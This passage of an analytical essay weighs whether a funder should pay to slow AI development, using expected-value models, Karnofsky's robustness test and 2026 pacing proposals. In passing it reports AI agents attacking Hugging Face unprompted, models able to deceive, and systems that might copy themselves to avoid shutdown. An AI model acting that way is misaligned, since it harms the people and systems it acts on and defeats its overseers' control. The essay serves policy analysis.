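The usual reply is that these arguments apply equally to buying malaria nets, leaving the money in the bank and doing nothing, so they give a funder no reason to prefer any of those to a bet on AI. DiGiovanni and several colleagues have explored a possible solution called bracketing, in which a person sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. A funder who accepts this can recommend malaria nets again, because the children who sleep under them clearly benefit. But bracketing may rule out a bet on which company leads in AI, since almost all of that bet's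 value lies in effects the funder would set aside.

Another reply is that a careful person can always name a best guess, and that even vague hunches contain information. Forecasting research supports this up to a point. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was a good deal more accurate than the typical individual's. But individuals did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, and most of the evidence that people can forecast at all comes from questions about the next two years, so it is weak support for an exact credence about 2100.

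A better reply is to accept the ranges and ask how wide they are. If the evidence supported any *q* from 50% to 80%, the campaign would be worth between 2.5 and 7 units, so every credence in that range would favour it. Mogensen's problem arises only when the range of possible worth includes both positive and negative values. That is easy to believe of a bet on which country should lead, because informed people already give opposite answers, but harder to believe of a grant to test whether AI systems will deceive their users. DiGiovanni can answer that effects nobody has imagined widen every range until it includes both, but how much they widen it is a judgement, and no formula produces the figures of −100 and 100 used above. His argument is therefore a serious objection to the bets on Karnofsky's list, but a weaker one to most of the grants that surround them.

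### An open objection

One familiar objection is that a gift to a careful company will make its rivals race harder. A funder has answered this objection if it makes a pilot grant, learns that the rivals' plans didn't change, and has good reason to think a larger gift wouldn't change them either. It has considered the objection but left it open if it interviews people at the rival companies, studies earlier races, and still thinks the critics are as likely to be right as wrong. If it never looks into whether rivals would race harder, it has not considered the objection, and Karnofsky's footnote plainly rules out spending billions.

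The footnote is less explicit about an objection that remains unresolved. Karnofsky wrote "well considered" rather than "answered" or "refuted", and people can consider an argument well and still be unsure about it. The natural reading, which his "somewhat" also suggests, is that an unresolved objection does not by itself rule out the bet.

A funder still has to lower its estimate when an objection remains open. If *q* is 50%, the campaign is worth 2.5 units, less than the 3 units from ordinary grants. An open objection can therefore make a bet worse than the alternative even when its expected value is still positive.

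Someone could object that "robustly" then adds nothing, since any bet with a slightly better expected value than its rivals would qualify. In 2014 Karnofsky used the word for views likely to survive further information, and a verdict that depends on whether *q* is 52% or 54% will not survive much new information. But he defined the 2022 phrase by the quality of the analysis, and a good analysis reports how easily its answer changes. A funder can honestly say that the bet looks good if only the size of the expected value changes across the range of credences it takes seriously, but not if the sign changes too.

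Permission to proceed despite unresolved objections is easy to abuse, because a funder can label any awkward criticism "considered, still open". Outsiders should ask whether the objection changed the funder's estimate, and by how much. If the estimate did not change, the funder either had an answer, which it should publish, or did not really consider the objection.

### Spending where both sides agree

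Disagreement about a probability matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose an existential catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a programme removes 1% of whatever risk there is. If *p* is the risk, then

value of the programme = *p* × 0.01 × 1,000 − cost

A programme that costs 0.5 units, including the good the money would have done elsewhere, is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5%. The typical concerned participant in the 2023 study, at 20%, would fund it, but the typical sceptic, at 0.12%, would not. If the programme costs only 0.005 units, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.05%, and both would fund it. Several sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance.

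Karnofsky uses the term "robustly helpful actions" for spending of this kind, because its value doesn't depend much on how hard alignment is or on whether competition or caution matters more. In a 2021 essay on making the best of the most important century, he listed research on alignment, research that clarifies strategy, work to make governments and societies kinder, and spreading ideas and building communities of people who take the problem seriously. Tests for dangerous abilities have a further advantage, because they bear on one of the few questions whose answers could change the minds of both sceptics and people who are concerned.

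However, such actions may be small compared with the problem. If a careful company's lead would determine how the century goes, a funder that spends only on research has passed up its best opportunity in order to avoid an argument. Few of these actions are neutral, either. Even safety research may speed up the race, and a funder that builds communities will probably recruit people who share its views.

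### Dividing the money among worldviews

Open Philanthropy has long used another approach, worldview diversification. In 2016 Karnofsky described it as putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of values and broad beliefs, such as that animals matter greatly or that the distant future does. One reason to diversify is that additional money usually does less good as a cause receives more funding. Another is that a funder active in several fields learns more and can change direction more easily. Karnofsky also argued from fairness that if the supporters of each worldview had to make a deal before learning which of them would have the most money, they might well agree to share it.

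Critics reply that splitting money between causes can greatly reduce the good it does. A funder who thinks that AI grants do 100 times as much good per dollar as grants elsewhere, and who gives half its money to other causes, loses almost half of the good it could have done. To justify the split, it needs to believe that the good done by each additional dollar of AI grants falls very quickly.

When the dispute is over whether a bet does good or harm, dividing the money can be worse than choosing the wrong side. Suppose a funder is 60% confident that company A should lead and 40% confident that company B should, and divides $1 billion accordingly. If each $1 billion shifts the odds by one percentage point, the $600 million for A raises its chance of leading by 0.6 points and the $400 million for B lowers it by 0.4. The net shift of 0.2 points would have cost $200 million on its own, so the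 other $800 million is wasted. Worldview diversification makes sense for choosing between malaria and AI, because malaria nets don't undo AI research, but it makes no sense when the grants work against each other.

### Bargains between opposed funders

Two separate funders can waste money in the same way, but they can also agree to stop. Suppose the first has $300 million for speeding up a careful company, and the second has $100 million for slowing it down. The first funder thinks each $100 million spent on speeding it up does 1 unit of good, while the second thinks it does 1 unit of harm. Their views on slowing it down are the reverse. Both think that $100 million spent on safety tests does 0.6 units of good.

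| | First funder's view | Second funder's view |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend as planned | 2 | −2 |
| Each moves $100 million to safety tests | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The net effect on the company is the same either way, so each funder gains 1.2 units by its own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such exchanges moral trade.

If the funders disagree about facts instead of values, they can bargain over those too. Suppose sceptics think there is a 10% chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, while concerned donors put the chance at 60%. They put $100 million into a common fund, which will go to the concerned donors' favourite programme if testers find such a system and to the sceptics' favourite if they don't. The concerned donors expect to direct $60 million on average and the sceptics $90 million, so both prefer this to splitting the money equally.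 However, their estimates can't both be right, and the money will arrive only once the question is settled, which may be too late to help.

To trust a bargain of this kind, each funder must be able to check that the other has withdrawn its money and hasn't sent it through an ally, and pledges that donors can revoke offer little security. Funders also need to know what their opponents believe, but the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament judged this badly. If deals became common, a donor might announce a campaign it never meant to run so that someone would pay it to stop. An agreement between two foundations also wouldn't bind the AI companies and governments, which spend far more.

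### Commitments that can end

A funder who thinks an objection is unresolved can proceed but promise to stop if the objection turns out to be right. Suppose that, in the campaign with *q* at 50%, stopping early again limits the harm to 1 unit, but now also frees 80% of the money for ordinary grants, which then do 2.4 units of good.

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1 + 2.4) = 5.7

That is more than twice the 2.5 units the campaign is worth without the condition, and well above the 3 units from ordinary grants. A much worse warning signal might miss half of the harmful cases and also stop the campaign in a fifth of the cases where nothing is wrong, when it has done only 1 unit of good.

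0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.4) + 0.25 × (−1 + 2.4) + 0.25 × (−5) = 3.44

Even with a poor signal, the campaign does slightly better than ordinary grants, as long as stopping it limits the harm. Most bets on which country leads don't meet that condition. Grantees will also struggle to hire good staff if their funding may end, and they will have a reason to hide bad news.

Writing the condition for ending a grant may be the hardest part. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about what would follow if AI greatly accelerated AI research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) explains that people still disagree considerably about how to interpret measurements of AI's research abilities. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about whether it should end a grant. A funder who promises to stop "if the race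 gets worse" is likely to face that argument later. The funder can mostly avoid it with a more specific condition, such as either of two named rivals cutting its safety testing to less than eight weeks, though such a condition may miss the harm that matters.

### Acting on the best guess

A funder that distrusts all these arrangements can act on its best estimate. This avoids paralysis, and it has the highest expected value if the estimate is sound. The funder also doesn't have to pretend that an argument is balanced when it finds one side more convincing.

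But the funder's estimate should already take account of the people who disagree, and there is more than one way to do that. The typical final estimates in the 2023 study were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. The programme that was worthwhile above 5% passes on the first method and fails on the second, and neither method is obviously wrong. The estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered people's answers by a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has measured by how much.

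AI may eventually give funders better guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claims that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But a funder's questions are conditional, such as how fast company B will move if company A receives $1 billion. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. A conditional forecast can also mislead a funder about causes, because donors may back company A just when every company is speeding up anyway.

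A funder that acts on its own best guess while others hold back also faces the unilateralist's curse, the risk that it is acting only because it has overestimated the plan's value. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that it can partly correct for this without consulting anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction lower their bids because the winner is usually the person who overestimated the prize. For the same reason, the only funder willing to pay for a campaign should lower its estimate of the campaign's value. It should also decide how to combine its own view with everyone else's before it sees which method favours the plan.

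## Would paying to slow AI development pass the test today?

A campaign for a general slowdown does not pass Karnofsky's test at the end of 2026, because a funder can't yet tell whether it would do more good than harm. Tools for checking that everyone keeps to an agreed slowdown come much closer to passing. Research on when to slow down passes easily as an ordinary grant, though it could probably use only a small part of a billion-dollar budget. The verdict on the campaign depends mostly on whether slowing down would let less careful companies or governments take the lead.

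Karnofsky himself listed a five-year delay in transformative AI among the outcomes a funder might pay for. The delays AI companies discussed in 2026 are shorter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an extra year or two, and by one estimate the steps his company has taken so far would gain a few weeks at most.

### Campaigns, tools and research

A funder who wants AI to arrive later could spend the money in three quite different ways.

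- It could campaign for a general slowdown. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, did so with an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.
- It could develop tools to verify a slowdown that companies or countries have agreed on. These might include inspectors inside AI companies, ways to monitor the computing power that goes into research, and a shared measure of how capable a model is.
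- It could pay for research on when to slow down, for how long, and what developers should have to show before they speed up again.

An older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how the three fit together. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, stop work if they find any, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. In the mildest version, only public pressure makes them stop. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause. In the third, they share one auditor and all stop if any of their models fails. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. Campaigners could help get such a law passed, but someone would still have to set the thresholds and check that developers had stopped.

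### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of companies including Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, who soon numbered 1,224, were asking for preparations and not for a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A funder therefore can't count them all as supporters of a general campaign to slow AI development.

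Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

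According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

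On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

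### What the extra time would be for

The strongest argument for delay is that safety researchers need the time. Amodei thinks they would have learned little from a pause in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

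Some evidence suggests that a company can use the time well. The delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But this is Anthropic's own count, and a company can fix its internal systems without learning whether its models share human goals.

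Some people who are more worried than Amodei think he asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but offers to drive slightly slower. Even if six more generations of models were each delayed by 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

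If these critics are right, the case for a long delay is stronger than Amodei thinks, but the case for a short one may be weaker. One extra year might achieve very little if alignment needs ten more years of research and a developer is safe only once that research is finished. But if each year of research removes some of the risk, even a short delay helps. No experiment has settled which assumption is closer to the truth, so a funder should treat the size of the benefit as an open question.

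A second argument is that governments need time to catch up. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly. But governments can sometimes act without new laws. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These decisions show that the American government can act quickly on one product, but they don't show that it can write good general rules quickly.

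Extra months also don't help if governments waste them. The best answer to this worry is that in the autumn of 2026, the White House encouraged American companies to admit independent evaluators and agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both steps are modest, and neither limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

The third argument is that companies may build AI much smarter than people before the public decides whether it wants that, leaving the public no real choice. Altman wrote on 30 November that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. This is a good reason to keep the choice open, and nobody has given a strong reply to it. It is a weaker reason for a donor to fund one side of the debate, because a billion-dollar campaign for a slowdown would itself shape what the public chooses. Reich complains that large philanthropy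 often does this.

### Whether the lead would change hands

Amodei himself makes much of the case against a unilateral slowdown. He thinks a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he regarded six weeks as a very substantial delay. By his account, only a few months usually separate the top American companies from each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

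The waiting period he proposes would use up a good deal of that margin. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, that would be between 29% and 83% of the American lead. The estimate is a median with a wide range around it, and it probably overstates the delay because it assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The US could also lose less of its lead if Chinese companies depend on American models and slow down too.

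People disagree about how far behind China is. Alberto thinks it is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West. Amodei wants to extend the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by stopping rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures might let the United States slow down for longer, but they might also make China less willing to sign an agreement. The state-run Global Times has called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

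The lead could also pass to a less careful company in the same country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies' leaders increasingly want to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would fall behind. Karnofsky had rejected this account in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, because he thought many developers would race whatever their rivals did. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, AI would slow down only slightly and the result would be bad overall.

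The two accounts support funding different things. If every company would prefer to go slower, a trusted way to check on rivals could be enough to get them to slow down. If some companies want to race, checking will only confirm that they are racing, and a slowdown will require a law. Karnofsky does favour such rules. He said in the same interview that he sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy plays an important part.

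Neither account fully fits what has happened since. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing within days of Amodei's essay, which is surprising given Karnofsky's description of the industry. But Google then released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing pacing, so the releases are probably better evidence of how Google would behave if a rival slowed down.

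Lifland offers the most developed response to the objection about China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. This would limit the damage from a failed negotiation, but even this response does not answer the objection, because it assumes that Washington would notice the failure in time and that companies could restart before losing their lead.

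### Benefits that would come later

Slowing AI development could also harm people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. In a 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Nick Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

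A simple calculation shows when a delay would help people now living. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives today, *p*′ the chance if it arrives a year later, and *m* the share of people who would die during that year. Suppose, generously to the case for speed, that AI would have saved all of them. The delay is better if

(1 − *p*′) × (1 − *m*) > 1 − *p*

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so *m* is about 0.7%. With *p* at 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 19.4%. That reduction of 0.6 percentage points is small compared with what Amodei expects from a year or two of alignment research, but someone who thinks safety research makes almost no progress would reasonably prefer to hurry.

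A much longer delay would be justified if future generations count equally. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Both ways of counting favour a short delay if safety improves by more than about 0.6 points a year, so a funder doesn't have to choose between them in that case. The objection about lost benefits therefore has a fair answer as long as the delay is short and researchers use it to improve safety. A delay of decades would be much harder to justify to people who are ill today.

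### Who controls the slowdown

Someone would have to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules in ways that keep newcomers out. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light regulation, but Amodei has one in regulation too, since rules written for today's leading companies may suit them.

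Amodei answers that a well-defined administrative process should limit arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks officials will have to make disputed judgements anyway, because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He still prefers this to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits. Neither proposal explains in detail what would happen if a government used its power over AI companies to favour its friends or to get the best models for itself.

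A race can concentrate power as well. If AI soon improves itself rapidly, whoever is a few months ahead could gain an advantage that nobody else can match. Karnofsky worries about AI systems so loyal to their owners that they put the worst people in charge. A funder has to compare the two dangers, and the answer depends heavily on how a particular law works. Supporters have begun to answer this objection but have left much of it unanswered.

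### Catching up afterwards

Faster progress afterwards may also cancel out a delay. In a 2023 essay for OpenAI, "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman argued that AGI could arrive more suddenly and dangerously if it came later, because computing power would build up in the meantime. Suppose the largest training runs would normally use four times as much computing power each year. If developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the first run afterwards can be 16 times as large as the last one before the pause. Safety researchers then have to deal with that jump without having studied the models in between.

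Lifland's modelling gives this worry some support. Anthropic delayed its pretraining run by at least six weeks but continued its research. Lifland's team estimates that this pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, although the team suspects its model slightly understates the delay. Researchers can apparently recover nearly all the lost time if only one stage of their work stops.

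The case for other kinds of slowdown is stronger. The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than six weeks, but Lifland's team expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do most office work by about four. The AI Futures Project would also limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, so that progress continued in smaller steps. This answers Altman's argument well, but so far it rests on a model of how AI research speeds up, not on any slowdown that has happened.

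### The calculation Open Philanthropy tried

Open Philanthropy tried to combine considerations like these in a rough spreadsheet, which Karnofsky called an "integrated model". His related questions included the effects of immigration rules, subsidies for chip factories and export controls. He also asked whether governments could enforce an agreement with each other, and whether one country would use what another had learned about alignment.

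A much smaller, invented model shows why he thought the spreadsheet was too brittle for high-stakes decisions. In it, a careful developer has a 90% chance of reaching transformative AI first, and a careless one has a 10% chance. The careful developer has a 20% chance of losing control. A future under human control is worth 100 and one without it is worth 0, so the outcome is worth 80 on average if the careful developer gets there first. It is worth 50 if the careless one does.

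value without a delay = 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77

A year's delay reduces the careful developer's risk but may let the careless one get ahead. The table shows how much the delay would raise or lower the figure of 77.

| Chance that the careless developer is first | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 3 points | Risk falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, because everyone slows down | +0.9 | +2.7 | +4.5 |
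| 15% | −0.65 | +1.05 | +2.75 |
| 20% | −2.2 | −0.6 | +1 |

In the middle column, a delay by careful developers alone goes from good to bad if the careless developer's chance is 20% instead of 15%, and no forecaster can reliably tell those figures apart. A shared delay, shown in the top row, is positive in every column, which is the kind of stable conclusion Open Philanthropy's team was looking for. Subtracting 0.7% from the value of the delayed future, to allow for everyone who dies during the year, doesn't change any of the signs.

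The model is still far too simple to guide a billion-dollar decision. It omits abuses of power by regulators, which could make even a shared delay harmful, and it assumes careless developers gain nothing from an extra year of safety research. It is useful for showing a funder where better evidence would matter most.

### The resistance a campaign would meet

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He is not against every limit, since his administration had restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. But a campaign for a general slowdown would have to change his mind, wait for his successor or persuade Congress to act without him. Beijing's hostile response makes a joint agreement look even harder to reach.

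Donors also fund both sides. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Most of this spending concerns regulation in general, not the pace of AI. Brockman has since signed an essay calling for limits on superintelligence, so donors who agree with one side on regulation may not take the same side on slowing AI.

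A funder with $1 billion could outspend these groups, at least at first. But opponents can also raise more, since AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose. If each extra dollar for a slowdown attracts another dollar against it, the campaign could cost far more than planned without changing the law. A large donation might also help opponents portray a slowdown as the project of a few rich people, which would be particularly awkward because so much of the available money comes from AI shares.

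### Would a general campaign pass?

To judge a campaign, a funder needs to know what kind of slowdown it would produce. Let *q* be the chance that success leads to a slowdown everyone joins, as in the top row of the table, and suppose that otherwise only careful developers slow down, as in the bottom row. If the delay reduces the risk by 3 points, the campaign does good when

2.7*q* − 0.6 × (1 − *q*) > 0, which means *q* > 0.18

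If the risk falls by only 1 point, *q* has to be above 71%. If it falls by 5 points, any value of *q* will do.

An optimist could point to the new hotline, the support from rival companies and the more than 1,200 employees asking for international tools, and put *q* at 40%. A pessimist could point to Trump and the Global Times and put it at 5%. Both estimates are reasonable, but they lead to opposite answers in the middle column. A funder who takes both seriously can't claim that the best analysis favours the campaign, so the campaign fails the positive test.

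Paying to slow AI development comes closer to passing the negative test now than it would have in 2022, because capable people have argued in public about nearly every objection. Amodei, Lifland and their critics quote and answer each other at length. But a funder would still have no good answer to what happens if China refuses, and only a partial one to who supervises the regulators. Anyone who spent billions now would be betting that a serious objection is wrong without having weakened it.

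Supporters can fairly answer that doing nothing is also a bet, because if AI is about to improve itself quickly, waiting for a better estimate of *q* could use up the time in which a slowdown would help. This is a strong argument for narrower campaigns. A funder could support a law that takes full effect only when other countries adopt similar limits, or pay for diplomacy between American and Chinese experts. Both target the top row of the table, though politicians could still remove the conditions and pass a weaker law that binds only careful companies.

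Anthropic bans lobbying with its public benefit fund's shares, so some of the new money couldn't fund a campaign anyway, though it could still fund research and many kinds of verification work.

### Would verification tools pass?

Outsiders currently have little way to check a company's claim that it has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is safe to start. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The piece accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because it also described the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would want better evidence.

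OpenAI faces the same problem. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when companies have reached the threshold for new safeguards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify them because they depend on OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI has not explained who would check the results or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find it hard to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

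Independent evaluators have made some progress. METR began working inside Anthropic after an agreement in October, and in November it reported that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. A slowdown agreement would need this kind of information. But Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer that wanted to cheat could refuse to admit evaluators, hide a training run, or describe work on new capabilities as safety research, which Anthropic exempts from its 14-day wait.

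A funder could pay for better tools without first deciding whether AI should slow down. They would be most useful in a slowdown that everyone joins, where the invented model gives a positive result in every column. If the chance that governments attempt such an agreement is 10%, and good tools would raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points, then the tools are worth buying when

0.1 × 0.2 × value of the agreement > cost of the tools

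The agreement therefore has to be worth more than 50 times the cost of the tools. For a $100 million programme, that is more than $5 billion, which the agreement would easily be worth if it made a global catastrophe even slightly less likely.

The best objection is that inspectors could also make it easier to enforce a slowdown in the United States alone, which is the kind most likely to do harm. The tools could also give a government false reassurance if developers learned to beat its tests, and inspectors might leak valuable secrets. If Trump and Xi never want an agreement, the tools may go unused.

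A funder can reduce most of these problems. It can put most of its money into verification methods that would work between rival countries, and hire experts to try to cheat each method before anyone relies on it. If the experts regularly managed to hide a large training run, the funder could drop that method and try another. Evaluators' findings would also be useful without any slowdown, because companies and governments would learn sooner when a model was becoming dangerous.

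Verification tools therefore come closest to passing the test as a large commitment. They look good under a wide range of assumptions, and the known objections are mostly about how to design them. The doubt is about scale, because few organisations do this work and a sudden billion dollars could pay for a lot of poor tools. A funder could start with tens of millions, then spend more on the methods that hold up against attempts to cheat them.

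### Would research on when to slow down pass?

Research on timing could affect both of the other purchases. A funder needs to know how much an extra year reduces the risk, how much of the lead a slowdown would lose, and whether a pause today would use up political support that might do more good later. Bostrom advises hurrying and then pausing, while Lifland calls for a pause as soon as possible. They differ partly because Bostrom counts only people now alive, and partly because they expect safety to improve at different rates.

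Researchers can make progress on some of these questions. They could compare Lifland's forecasts with how much time Anthropic's waiting period adds. They could ask experts from several countries which test results should trigger a slowdown, then check whether the experts interpret the same result the same way. Even a rough estimate of the effect of one year's safety work might rule out a column of the table.

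The main objection is that research can become an excuse for delaying limits. A company that opposes limits could keep asking for more evidence until they no longer matter, and any trigger that researchers propose may come too late if AI is improving quickly. A funder can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for each project and asking for a best guess instead of a final answer. It is also possible that nobody with power will read the results, but then the funder loses only the grant.

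Such projects pass both tests at the scale of ordinary grants, and a funder can begin them this month. Karnofsky's standard was designed for larger commitments, since even a generous programme of these projects would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, not billions. The projects are valuable because they could change the larger decision about whether to fund a slowdown. If the research showed that a year of delay lowers risk by five points, a general campaign would look good in the invented model even when careless developers gain ground. If the reduction were only one point, the funder should back a slowdown only when rivals are very likely to join.
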